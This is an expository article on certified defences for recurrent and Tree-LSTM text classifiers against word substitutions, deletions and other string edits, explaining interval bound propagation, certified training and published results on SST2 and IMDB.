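# Certified defences for recurrent and recursive neural networks against string transformations

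## What a robustness certificate for text says

A certified defence for a text classifier is a way of training the classifier and then proving, one input at a time, that no edit from a stated set makes its answer wrong. Researchers call the proof a certificate. They want such proofs because small edits can make a neural network misclassify text it had classified correctly. For instance, a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative can get a review wrong after a word is repeated, replaced with a synonym or, in the case of "the", deleted. Recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, and recursive networks, which combine its words along its parse tree, are hard to certify because a change to one word affects everything the network computes afterwards.

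*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) gives an example from SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In one sentence, labelled negative, the reviewer was perplexed to "watch it unfold with an astonishing lack of passion or uniqueness". An ordinarily trained network labels the sentence positive when "astonishing lack" is changed to "astounding absence". A second example combines different kinds of edit. The network also labels "this is pretty dicey material" positive after "becomes" replaces "is" and both "pretty" and the full stop are duplicated.

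If a permitted edit to a sentence changes the network's prediction, the network is not robust on that sentence. A search that finds no such edit doesn't prove robustness, because it may have missed one. A certificate proves that no permitted edit changes the prediction, including edits nobody thought to try.

### Perturbation spaces and the worst-case loss

Fix a finite set of symbols, which may be English words or single characters. A string is a finite sequence of symbols. A perturbation space S is a function that takes a string x to a set of strings S(x), namely everything that the allowed edits can make out of x, with x itself included. (In practice a short list of match-and-replace rules defines S, each with a budget: a cap on how many times the rule may apply to one input.) Write F for the network and y for the correct label of x. The network is robust on the pair (x, y) if

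$$\forall z \in S(x):\; F(z) = y.$$

In this formula, y is the correct label, not necessarily the network's output on x. Since x belongs to S(x), an input that the network misclassifies can never count as robust. The definition also assumes that y is the correct label for every string in S(x). Proofs don't check this assumption, so it depends on the judgement of whoever writes the edit rules. If a careless rule allows edits that change the correct label, a valid proof can certify that the network mislabels the edited strings.

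Verification methods prefer one number to a condition on a whole set. Suppose the network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Let the loss L(z, y) be the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. It is negative exactly when the right label wins outright, so robustness on (x, y) amounts to

$$\max_{z \in S(x)} L(z, y) < 0.$$

Zhang and colleagues require only that the loss have this pattern of signs. The difference of scores is a natural candidate, and Li, Xie and Li (2020) state the problem using the same difference with the sign reversed in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, would not work unmodified because it is never negative.

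With this restatement, a method can prove robustness without computing the maximum loss exactly, because any negative upper bound on it is enough. Suppose S(x) contains three strings, with losses of −2.1, −1.3 and −0.4. The worst-case loss is −0.4. An upper bound of −0.1 would prove robustness, but an upper bound of 0.3 would be inconclusive, even though the network classifies all three strings correctly.

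With three strings one would of course just try them all. The trouble is how fast the set grows. If a sentence offers n places for an edit, with m alternatives at each place, a budget of δ allows

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\delta} \binom{n}{j}\, m^j$$

strings, which for small budgets grows roughly like the δ-th power of nm. Twenty words with three synonyms each give 61 strings at a budget of one and 32,551 at a budget of three; without a budget there are about a trillion. Combining several kinds of edit roughly multiplies the counts. Whole reviews are far longer than twenty words, and Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, put the median number of substituted versions of a review in their data at 10³¹. Random sampling is no way round this if the aim is proof, since a single bad string among the 10³¹ is enough to make the statement false.

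### Sound methods, complete methods and three accuracies

A verifier is a program that tries to establish that a network is robust on a given input over a given perturbation space. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the network is robust whenever the verifier returns "true". It is complete if it returns "true" whenever the network is robust.

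Trying every string is sound and complete but far too slow. An attack, which is a heuristic search for a harmful edit, is trivially complete if "found nothing" is read as "true", because the search cannot find a harmful edit where none exists. It is not sound, because it can miss an edit that does exist. Most methods that produce certificates for LSTMs are sound but incomplete. They compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as in the example with −0.1 and 0.3.

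Incomplete methods are used because they are faster. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, and the complete methods in their survey have worst-case running times exponential in the size of the network. But when an incomplete method fails to certify x, either some string in S(x) fools the network or the bound was too loose to show that none does, and the failure alone does not show which.

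Three measures of a trained network follow from this, and much confusion about published results comes from mixing them up. Exhaustive accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the network is robust, as established by trying every string. Certified accuracy is the share for which a particular verifier produces a certificate. Attack accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a particular search for harmful edits. For the same network, test set and perturbation space,

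$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{exhaustive} \;\le\; \text{attack}.$$

The left inequality follows from soundness, since every input with a certificate is robust. The right one holds because no search within S(x) can find a successful attack on a robust input. When S(x) is too large to compute exhaustive accuracy, certified accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on it and accuracy under attack gives an upper bound, which is how Jia and colleagues use the two measures.

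The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very wide. Zhang and colleagues report all the numbers for an ordinarily trained LSTM on SST2, allowing up to two deletions of stop words (such as "the" and "of") and up to two synonym substitutions. The network classified 84.6% of the unedited test sentences correctly. They attacked it with HotFlip, which uses the network's gradients to pick damaging edits. For 71.9% of the sentences, the network was correct on the original and on all five of HotFlip's best candidates. Exhaustive accuracy was 68.9%, but their verifier, ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), certified only 4.6%. Nearly two thirds of the test sentences were therefore robust but uncertified, so the 4.6% reflects the difficulty of verifying this network and is a badly misleading measure of its fragility.

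Soundness proofs of this kind treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where even the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, rounding towards minus infinity, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues recently built networks that detect such differences in the machine they run on and change their outputs accordingly, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs. Because they designed these networks to defeat verifiers, the result doesn't show how often an ordinarily trained classifier would violate its certificate. It does show that claims of soundness should be limited to the real-valued model.

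### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and Tree-LSTMs

A network handles a word as a vector of numbers, the word's embedding. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a further vector that summarises the words so far, and updates it with the same function at every word. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, give the plain version as

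$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

where x_t is the embedding of the t-th word, h_{t−1} is the previous state, and training fixes the matrices W and U and the vector b. The function tanh squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. After the last word, a final layer turns the last state into one score per label.

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sentences. The gradients that drive learning can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of steps, so connections between distant words tend to get lost. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, addresses this with a memory cell c_t that can carry information over many steps, and with gates that control what enters and leaves it:

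$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W^{(i)} x_t + U^{(i)} h_{t-1} + b^{(i)}) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W^{(f)} x_t + U^{(f)} h_{t-1} + b^{(f)}) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W^{(o)} x_t + U^{(o)} h_{t-1} + b^{(o)}) \\
u_t &= \tanh(W^{(u)} x_t + U^{(u)} h_{t-1} + b^{(u)}) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t \\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}$$

The logistic function σ maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vector u_t is candidate content for the memory. The input gate i_t sets how much of u_t enters the memory, the forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory is kept (despite the name, a value near 1 keeps it), and the output gate o_t sets how much of the memory passes into h_t. Because the next step uses both c_t and h_t, Zhang and colleagues join them into one vector and call it the state, so in their usage the hidden state of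 an LSTM includes the memory cell.

The last two lines matter most for verification because there the LSTM multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, such as f_t and c_{t−1}, and an edit to the text can change both at once. In a simple feed-forward network, every multiplication has a fixed weight on one side.

A Tree-LSTM does the same job on a parse tree. Tai and colleagues define several kinds; the one relevant to certification works on binary constituency trees, where each phrase splits into two smaller phrases until single words remain. Only the leaves receive word embeddings. An inner node combines the states (h₁, c₁) and (h₂, c₂) of its left and right children, and it has a separate forget gate for each:

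$$\begin{aligned}
f_k &= \sigma(U^{(f)}_{k1} h_1 + U^{(f)}_{k2} h_2 + b^{(f)}), \quad k = 1, 2 \\
c &= i \odot u + f_1 \odot c_1 + f_2 \odot c_2 \\
h &= o \odot \tanh(c)
\end{aligned}$$

The node computes the vectors i, o and u from h₁ and h₂ in the same way, each with its own matrices. Two forget gates let the node treat its children differently. For example, if the left child is a noun phrase and the right child is a verb phrase, training can push f₁ towards 0 and f₂ towards 1, so that the verb phrase dominates the result. The classifier takes the root's state as input. An ordinary LSTM is the special case in which the tree is a chain.

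### Arithmetic on intervals

Abstract interpretation is the usual tool for bounding the worst-case loss over S(x) without listing the members of S(x). Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in the 1970s for reasoning about computer programs without executing them. It runs the computation once on a simple description of a set of values, instead of many times on single values, and every step must keep all the values that could occur within the description. When the descriptions are intervals, the method is called interval bound propagation.

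It starts with an abstraction of the input. For a finite set X of numbers, the tightest interval is

$$\alpha(X) = [\min X, \max X].$$

Zhang and colleagues use a toy example with one-dimensional embeddings, 0.1 for "movie" and 0.15 for "film". If either word can appear at a given position, the network receives the interval [0.1, 0.15]. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, each with its own interval, so the permitted words are represented by a box in a high-dimensional space. Most points in the box are not the embedding of any word, but the representation is still sound because the box contains every permitted word.

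Each operation in the network then needs a version for intervals. Addition adds the ends:

$$[l, u] + [l', u'] = [l + l',\; u + u'].$$

A function g that never decreases, such as tanh, σ or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), maps [l, u] to [g(l), g(u)], so ReLU turns [−1, 2] into [0, 2]. For a weighted sum with fixed weights, the upper end uses the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. With weights 2 and −1 and inputs in [0, 1] and [3, 5], the largest value is 2·1 − 3 = −1 and the smallest is 2·0 − 5 = −5.

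That covers the gates of an LSTM, which are weighted sums followed by σ or tanh. The products were the missing piece, and Jia and colleagues supplied the rule for them:

$$[l_1, u_1] \cdot [l_2, u_2] = [\min C, \max C], \qquad C = \{l_1 l_2,\; l_1 u_2,\; u_1 l_2,\; u_1 u_2\}.$$

If two factors each range over an interval, the four products of their endpoints are enough to bound their product. When one factor is fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its minimum and maximum occur at the ends of that other factor's interval.

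An example with made-up numbers shows how the rules combine in one memory update. If the forget gate lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the old memory in [−1, 2], the products of their endpoints are −0.4, 0.8, −0.6 and 1.2, so the gated old memory lies in [−0.6, 1.2]. If the input gate lies in [0.5, 0.7] and the candidate in [0.2, 0.3], their product lies in [0.10, 0.21]. The new memory is the sum of the two products, so it lies in [−0.5, 1.41], and its tanh lies in about [−0.46, 0.89].

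Edits that change the length of a sentence call for one more operation. Different strings can bring the network to the same point in the original sentence with quite different states, and to keep a separate box for each string would bring back the explosion that the method is there to avoid. The join replaces two intervals by the smallest interval that contains both:

$$[l, u] \sqcup [l', u'] = [\min(l, l'),\; \max(u, u')].$$

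Joining the intervals [1, 2] and [10, 12] gives [1, 12], which includes the values between 2 and 10 even though no string produces them. Suppose the final layer gives the wrong label only when this coordinate is between 5 and 6. The network then labels every string correctly, but the certificate fails because the joined interval includes values between 5 and 6.

Joins loosen the bounds, and so does interval arithmetic, because it does not track how quantities depend on each other. If a lies in [0, 1], the rules put a − a in [−1, 1], although it is always 0. In an LSTM, the gates and the candidate all depend on the same word and the same previous state, so this loosening occurs at every step.

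The verifier uses the intervals for the final label scores to decide whether to certify an input. Suppose the score of the right label lies in [1.2, 2.0] and that of the only other label in [0.3, 0.9]. The loss is then at most 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, and the input is certified because this bound is negative. If the second interval had been [0.3, 1.5], the bound would have been 0.3 and the verifier could not have certified the input. The whole procedure is sound because each operation takes intervals that contain every true value and produces an interval that also does.

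### Certified training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the examples as they are. Robust training aims instead to choose the network's parameters θ so as to minimise the average worst-case loss,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{z \in S(x)} L_\theta(z, y) \Big],$$

and the inner maximum is as intractable here as it was in verification. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, distinguishes two ways of approximating it. One can search S(x) for a bad string and train on that, which gives a lower bound on the true maximum. Or one can enclose S(x) in a larger set and propagate it through the network, which gives an upper bound. Certified training is the second: it minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

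Jia and colleagues mix the two aims of accuracy and provability. With u(z, θ) for the interval upper bound on the loss of a training example z, and f(z, θ) for its ordinary loss, they minimise the sum over the training set of

$$(1 - \kappa)\, f(z, \theta) + \kappa\, u(z, \theta),$$

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the worst case. The bound is itself the output of a chain of simple operations, so the usual gradient methods apply to it without much change.

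A sound verifier issues only valid certificates, however the network was trained. Certified training makes the verifier succeed more often, because it steers the parameters towards values for which the intervals stay narrow. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) argued that interval bounds can be quite weak on networks in general, but that an image classifier trained with a suitable loss and schedule adapts until the bound is tight.

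*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for a certain one-dimensional dataset of three points, no feed-forward ReLU network of any shape is completely provably robust under interval analysis, even though networks with a single hidden layer can be completely robust on it. The theorem covers feed-forward networks, not LSTMs, but it still gives reason to doubt that training alone will always close the gap between being robust and being provably robust with intervals.

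## 2019–2020: Word substitution, and why recurrence loosens the bounds

In 2019 two groups used interval bound propagation to certify text classifiers against word substitutions. Jia and colleagues certified three networks on film reviews, and the LSTM did worse than the two simpler ones. They suspected that this was because looseness in the bounds can grow along the LSTM's long computation paths. Some arithmetic with made-up numbers supports this explanation and shows other difficulties with recurrent networks.

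### Why the intervals widen

A feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network updates its state once per word, so a verifier has to pass its intervals through as many updates as the sentence has words. Every update contains weighted sums, and for those the interval rules give

$$\text{width}\Big(\sum_j a_j z_j\Big) = \sum_j |a_j|\;\text{width}(z_j).$$

The absolute values loosen the bounds because deviations that would cancel in the real network add up here. For example, if each update rotates a state of two numbers by 45 degrees, each new coordinate is the sum or difference of the old ones divided by √2. Two intervals of width w therefore become intervals of width 2w/√2 = √2·w. The true set of states never grows, because a rotation preserves sizes, but the box around it widens by a factor of √2 at every step and is 32 times as wide after ten. Two steps make a quarter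 turn, which maps a square centred on the origin exactly onto itself, yet the box computed step by step has doubled in width.

In a real network, tanh keeps each coordinate of the hidden state between −1 and 1, so the box cannot grow for ever. But an interval that covers most of that range is of little use to the verifier. Training can help more by keeping the sum of the absolute weights in every row of the matrix U below 1, so that each update of a plain recurrent network shrinks the uncertainty inherited from the previous state. Each update then also shrinks the information about earlier words, so a network that is easy to bound for this reason has a short memory.

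Interval arithmetic also ignores how quantities depend on each other, which loosens the bounds further in networks with gates. The gated recurrent unit, a close relative of the LSTM, computes its new state as (1 − z)h + zg, where h is the old state, g is the candidate and z is a gate. If h and g both equal 1 and z lies anywhere in [0.2, 0.8], the result is always 1. The interval rules bound each product by [0.2, 0.8], as though z and 1 − z could both be large at once, so the bound on the sum is [0.4, 1.6]. Rewriting the update as h + z(g − h) gives exactly 1, but this form no longer gives exact bounds when h is uncertain, because h occurs twice. With h and g both in [0, 1], the true result stays in [0, 1], while the rewritten formula gives [−0.8, 1.8] and the original gives [0, 1.6]. An LSTM has the same problem, even though its forget and input gates are separate.

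The products do damage of their own. When neither factor can be negative, the width of a product is

$$\text{mid}(f)\,\text{width}(c) + \text{mid}(c)\,\text{width}(f),$$

where mid is the midpoint of an interval. Uncertainty about a gate therefore passes into the memory in proportion to the memory's size, even if the verifier knows the memory exactly. A cell that certainly holds 5 and passes through a forget gate in [0.8, 1] ends up in [4, 5], and two more such steps make it [2.56, 5]. No tanh caps the cell's own contents; it acts only on the copy that enters the hidden state. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) names precise bounds for these non-linear operations as the main challenge in certifying LSTMs, and some verifiers, POPQORN (2019) among them, enclose them between sloping planes instead of constants.

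Input boxes built for substitutions do not cover insertions and deletions. With substitutions alone, the verifier can give each position one box that contains the words allowed there. But deleting the first word of "the film is not very good" moves every later word forward one position, so the boxes no longer contain the words that the network reads. The verifier could enlarge every box to include the next word, but the five remaining positions would then allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including "film film not not good", although deleting one word can produce only six strings. The network also performs five updates on the edited sentence instead of six.

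According to *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), plain interval bound propagation cannot verify robustness to insertions and deletions because they change the length of the input. Certificates for substitutions don't help either. *CERT-ED* (2024) notes that inserting a single word voids those based on random sampling.

### Synonym sets as boxes

Jia and colleagues considered substitutions only, so every edited text kept its length. Each word had a set of allowed words, including the word itself, and an adversary could replace all the words at once. The team adapted these sets from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues. A word's candidates were its nearest neighbours (at most eight, within a distance limit) in a vector space that keeps antonyms far apart. At test time, a language model also removed any candidate that made the surrounding text much less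 likely.

The earlier attack changed one word at a time and looked up neighbours again in the altered text. The same word could therefore change repeatedly and drift in meaning, and one substitution could affect which others were allowed. Jia and colleagues computed all the sets of allowed substitutions from the original text and let each word change only once. This gave them the clearly defined S(x) that a robustness proof requires.

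Jia and colleagues checked whether a network could be made robust to word substitutions simply by giving all neighbouring words the same embedding, so that it could not distinguish them. Chains of neighbours joined 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single class, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

So they kept the embeddings distinct and enclosed each set in the smallest box that contains it.

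How well a box fits depends on the direction of the axes. Two synonyms at (0, 0) and (1, 1) require the whole unit square, but if the axes turn by 45 degrees, the box shrinks to the line between the two points. Jia and colleagues therefore placed a trainable layer, a linear map followed by ReLU, between the pre-trained embeddings and the boxes, so that training could orient the embeddings to make the boxes tighter. With this set-up, a convolutional network reached 72.5% certified accuracy on development data, but without the layer, or with boxes drawn before it, they could not get above 52.2%.

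### The interval LSTM cell

Chained along the LSTM's equations, the interval rules produce a cell that takes boxes for the word, the previous hidden state and the previous memory, and returns boxes for the new state and memory. Write superscripts m and r for the midpoint and half-width of a box, and |W| for the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The forget gate becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
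p &= W^{(f)} x_t^{m} + U^{(f)} h_{t-1}^{m} + b^{(f)} \\
q &= |W^{(f)}|\, x_t^{r} + |U^{(f)}|\, h_{t-1}^{r} \\
f_t &\in [\,\sigma(p - q),\; \sigma(p + q)\,]
\end{aligned}$$

The input gate, the output gate and the candidate follow the same pattern with their own weights, and the candidate uses tanh in place of σ. Gates are never negative, so of the four endpoint products only two can be the smallest and only two the largest. With lower ends underlined and upper ends overlined, the memory update is

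$$\begin{aligned}
\underline{c}_t &= \min(\underline{f}_t\, \underline{c}_{t-1},\; \overline{f}_t\, \underline{c}_{t-1}) + \min(\underline{i}_t\, \underline{u}_t,\; \overline{i}_t\, \underline{u}_t) \\
\overline{c}_t &= \max(\underline{f}_t\, \overline{c}_{t-1},\; \overline{f}_t\, \overline{c}_{t-1}) + \max(\underline{i}_t\, \overline{u}_t,\; \overline{i}_t\, \overline{u}_t)
\end{aligned}$$

for each coordinate separately. The new hidden state comes from the output gate and tanh(c_t) by the same product rule.

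The upper bound on the forget gate largely determines how much the memory interval widens over a long text. Suppose that at every step the forget gate lies in [0.8, 0.9] and the new content, i_t ⊙ u_t, in [0.1, 0.2]. Starting from an empty memory, the interval is [0.1, 0.2] after one word, [0.18, 0.38] after two and about [0.24, 0.54] after three. It approaches [0.5, 2], whose width of 1.5 is fifteen times what a single word contributes. If the forget gate could reach 1, the upper end would instead rise by 0.2 with every word. Certified training can therefore narrow the final bounds by adjusting the gates.

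To classify film reviews, Jia and colleagues ran one LSTM forwards and one backwards over the text, averaged the hidden states and passed the average to a small feed-forward network. Averaging gives every word a short route to the output as well as the long one through all the later states.

### Growing the boxes during training

They trained the network on the weighted objective from before, with κ as the weight on the worst-case bound. Following Gowal and colleagues, they enlarged the boxes gradually during training. A factor ε scales each box from a single point at the original word's embedding (ε = 0) to its full size (ε = 1). If the original word is at 0.1 and its box is [0.1, 0.15], the network trains on [0.1, 0.125] when ε is 0.5. For the LSTM, they raised ε from 0 to 1 and κ from 0 to 0.8 over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), then continued training with both fixed at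 those final values.

On 1,000 development reviews, this schedule gave the LSTM a certified accuracy of 62.5%. With full boxes from the start and κ still rising, accuracy fell to 43.7%. Jia and colleagues conclude that growing the boxes slowly is important, but the evidence for the LSTM is less clear, because it reached 62.0% with both ε and κ fixed from the start. The convolutional network's accuracy dropped from 72.5% to 67.6% and 65.3% under these two alternatives, respectively.

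### Results on film reviews

The IMDB data set consists of film reviews, often hundreds of words long, with a positive or negative label. Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary. The perturbation space contained no substitutes for these words, so a network could otherwise have obtained certificates by basing its predictions on them.

They compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four copies of each training review with random word substitutions. Their attack was a genetic algorithm that altered and recombined a population of 60 edited reviews over 40 rounds. The table shows accuracy under this attack, followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, on 1,000 random test reviews. The bag-of-words network averages the word vectors, so it ignores word order.

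| Training | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6 / 0.8 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 6.9 / 0.0 |
| Data augmentation | 34.6 / 3.5 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 33.0 / 0.0 |
| Certified | 70.5 / 68.9 | 75.0 / 74.2 | 64.7 / 63.0 |

The LSTM received no certificates after ordinary training, but received them for 63.0% of the reviews after certified training. Since exhaustive accuracy lies between the two numbers in a table cell, loose bounds can hide the certified-trained LSTM's robustness on at most 1.7% of the reviews. Nearly all of its deficit of about eleven points against the convolutional network must therefore come from reviews that it already misclassifies or that a substitution can make it misclassify. A plausible explanation is that loose bounds hurt the LSTM during training, when keeping intervals narrow over hundreds of updates restricted what it could learn. The experiment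 does not isolate that cause.

Certified training also took two to four times as long per epoch as ordinary training. It lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unedited test reviews from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% on the training reviews, so it was underfitting. Checking certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds with the convolutional network, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

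### A test of memory

Jia and colleagues also tested whether an LSTM with narrow intervals could still retain information across a sequence. Their artificial task, which a bag-of-words model cannot solve, was to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same. The LSTM read from left to right, and the classifier received only its final hidden state, so the network had to carry the first word through all the updates. The perturbations could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training on 4,000 random sequences of 3 to 10 words, the network had 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences.

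They used 300-dimensional hidden states and trained with the ordinary loss for 50 epochs before introducing boxes, because otherwise training got stuck in poor solutions.

The result shows that interval bounds need not destroy an LSTM's memory within a few steps. But the task is about the easiest one for intervals that still requires memory. The words that change never affect the right answer, so the network can learn to ignore them, whereas in a review the words that change often express the sentiment. The first and last words stay fixed, with at most eight words between them.

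A rough calculation shows how the bounds loosen with length. Suppose training has made the cell almost ignore the middle words, with the forget gate in [0.99, 1], the input gate in [0, 0.01] and the candidate in [−1, 1]. A memory that starts at 1 then lies in [0.85, 1.08] after eight words. After seventy words the interval is [−0.01, 1.70], and the verifier can no longer determine even the sign of the stored value. A network could compensate by keeping the forget gate closer to 1 and the input gate closer to 0, but a test with ten words gives no evidence that training would achieve this over a review of several hundred.

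### Limiting the number of substitutions

In the experiments on reviews, an adversary could replace every word. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allowed at most δ substitutions, either synonyms for words or typing errors for characters. A box cannot represent this limit because it has a separate interval for each position, so it includes the case where every symbol changes at once.

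They used a simplex instead. Let x₀ be the vector of all the embeddings in the original sentence, and let p₁, …, p_M be the corresponding vectors for the M sentences that differ from it by one substitution. The simplex consists of all weighted averages of the points

$$x_0 \quad\text{and}\quad x_0 + \delta\,(p_m - x_0), \qquad m = 1, \dots, M.$$

It contains every sentence with k ≤ δ substitutions at different positions. Such a sentence differs from x₀ by the sum of k single changes, so it is a weighted average of the k corresponding points, each with weight 1/δ, and x₀, with weight 1 − k/δ.

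If the first layer is a weighted sum followed by a monotone function, its extreme values over the simplex occur at the vertices. The verifier therefore passes all M + 1 vertices through the first layer, takes the smallest and largest value of each output, and continues with ordinary intervals. For example, if ten words each have the value 0, and at most two can be replaced by words with the value 1, a first layer that adds up all ten values has bounds of [0, 2] with the simplex and [0, 10] with the box.

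Huang and colleagues tested shallow convolutional networks on film-review sentences from SST and news articles from AG News. Because their budgets were small, they could also compute exhaustive accuracy. With up to three typing errors, some SST sentences had more than 1.4 million variants. Under these edits, a character-level network trained against HotFlip had 74.9% accuracy against that attack but an exhaustive accuracy of 25.8%. Certified training gave 73.1% on both measures, and its accuracy on unedited sentences was 74.2%, about five points below that of the HotFlip-trained network. The difference was much smaller for word substitution, where exhaustive accuracy was 76.5% after certified training and 74.6% after training against HotFlip. Synonym substitution produces far fewer variants than typing errors do, so there are fewer for the attack to miss.

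Huang and colleagues warned that their bounds would probably be looser in deeper networks, and they left recurrent networks to future work. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* why the simplex does not carry over directly. It needs a first layer that is a weighted sum, and it helps only if that layer mixes different positions. In the ten-word example, if the first layer handled each word separately, the simplex would give it [0, 2] for every word, whereas the plain box gives [0, 1]. An LSTM reads one word at a time and has gates from the first step.

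Xu and colleagues found a way to count substitutions for any network, the LSTM included. Their method first computes a linear bound. It replaces each non-linear operation with linear functions that lie above and below it, then combines these until the network's output has a lower bound of the form

$$b + \sum_{t=1}^{n} W_t\, e(\hat{w}_t),$$

where ŵ_t is the word that actually stands at position t and e(ŵ_t) is its embedding. Let the output be the score of the right label minus that of a wrong one. If the bound stays positive for every permitted choice of words, the wrong label can never win.

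It remains to find the lowest value of this sum when at most δ words may change. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value of b plus the first i terms, with exactly j of the first i words replaced. With no replacements there is nothing to choose:

$$g(i, 0) = b + \sum_{t=1}^{i} W_t\, e(w_t).$$

Otherwise, word i either stays, in which case the j replacements all lie among the earlier words, or it changes, in which case j − 1 of them do. Taking the better option for the adversary gives

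$$g(i,j) = \min\Big( g(i-1,j) + W_i\, e(w_i),\;\; g(i-1,j-1) + \min_{w' \in S(w_i)} W_i\, e(w') \Big),$$

where S(w_i) holds the substitutes for w_i, and impossible cases, with more replacements than words, count as infinite. The bound for a budget of δ is the smallest of g(n, 0), …, g(n, δ). The entries of this table are partial sums of the linear bound. The LSTM's hidden states do not appear in it, which is why the same procedure works for any architecture.

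Suppose b = 0.6 and a sentence has three words, which contribute 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4. Their most harmful substitutes contribute 0.1, −0.5 and −0.4.

| Words read | No replacement | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The sentence is certified for a budget of two, where the bound is 0.1, but not for three. (Because the terms are independent, subtracting the δ largest drops, which are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 here, from 1.4 gives the same result.) The minimum is exact for the linear bound and ranges over real words, not boxes, so any looseness comes from the linear bound itself. In the version that Xu and colleagues used for certified training, the method needs intervals for the quantities inside the network before it can choose its linear functions. It computes these intervals by plain interval propagation, which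 lets every word change, so the budget is applied only at the end.

The linear bounds gave a negligible gain over plain intervals on LSTMs. Xu and colleagues trained small bidirectional LSTMs on SST2, with sentences cut to 32 tokens and a training budget of six substitutions. Certified accuracy averaged 76.6% with the linear bounds and 76.2% with plain intervals, over five training runs with standard deviations of about 1.5 points. Neither figure changed as the test budget rose from one to six. The training schedule accounts for much of this, because its last epochs used plain intervals and so prepared the network for unlimited substitutions. When they used only the linear bounds during training, with a training budget of one, certified accuracy fell from 77.3% for one test substitution to 72.0% for six. But a network trained with plain intervals on the same budget did better, with 78.2%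 at every test budget.

Their results for ordinary training are more informative about recurrence. Using their tightest linear bounds and a budget of one, they certified none of the test sentences for the LSTM and 65.0% for a one-layer Transformer, which relates words through attention instead of passing a state along. Both models were accurate on unedited sentences, the LSTM at 84.9% and the Transformer at 82.0%. The two are not perfectly comparable because they had simplified the Transformer's normalisation to make it easier to verify, but a gap that large is consistent with the arithmetic on chained updates and gates.

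### Deleting words without a recurrent state

*Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) provided a certificate for word deletion, using a network without recurrence. It studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models for this task can be under-sensitive, meaning that their predictions may stay the same even when large parts of the text are deleted. Welbl and colleagues therefore required that the model never become more confident in its prediction when arbitrary subsets of the words are deleted, instead of requiring the label to stay the same.

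They verified this with interval bounds for the decomposable attention model, which compares the words of the two sentences and adds up the results. On the test set of SNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs, they verified the property for 18.4% of samples after interval-based training and 2.8% after standard training. Deletion is manageable in this architecture because it removes terms from sums without putting later words in the wrong place, whereas in an LSTM it changes the state that every subsequent update receives.

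## 2020: Describing string transformations as programs

The first certified defences for text each covered fixed types of edit. Jia and colleagues' boxes handle synonyms, and Welbl and colleagues' bounds handle deletions in one architecture, so combining the two kinds of edit required a new method. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) let users specify the permitted edits. They designed a small language for describing edits and a training method, A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training), that works from such a description. A3T does not certify robustness over the full perturbation space, but ARC, the 2021 LSTM verifier, uses the same language.

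### Match and replace

A string transformation T is a pair (φ, f). The match function φ takes a piece of consecutive symbols and returns 1 if the rule applies to it and 0 if not. In practice it is a regular expression, a standard notation for text patterns. The replacement function f takes a matched piece and returns the set of strings that may stand in its place. A specification lists transformations with their budgets:

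$$S = \{(T_1, \delta_1), \dots, (T_n, \delta_n)\}.$$

For example, the rule for deleting stop words matches "are" and "at", and its replacement function returns a set whose only member is the empty string. With a budget of one, "They are at school" can become "They at school" or "They are school", or stay as it is. A budget of two adds "They school".

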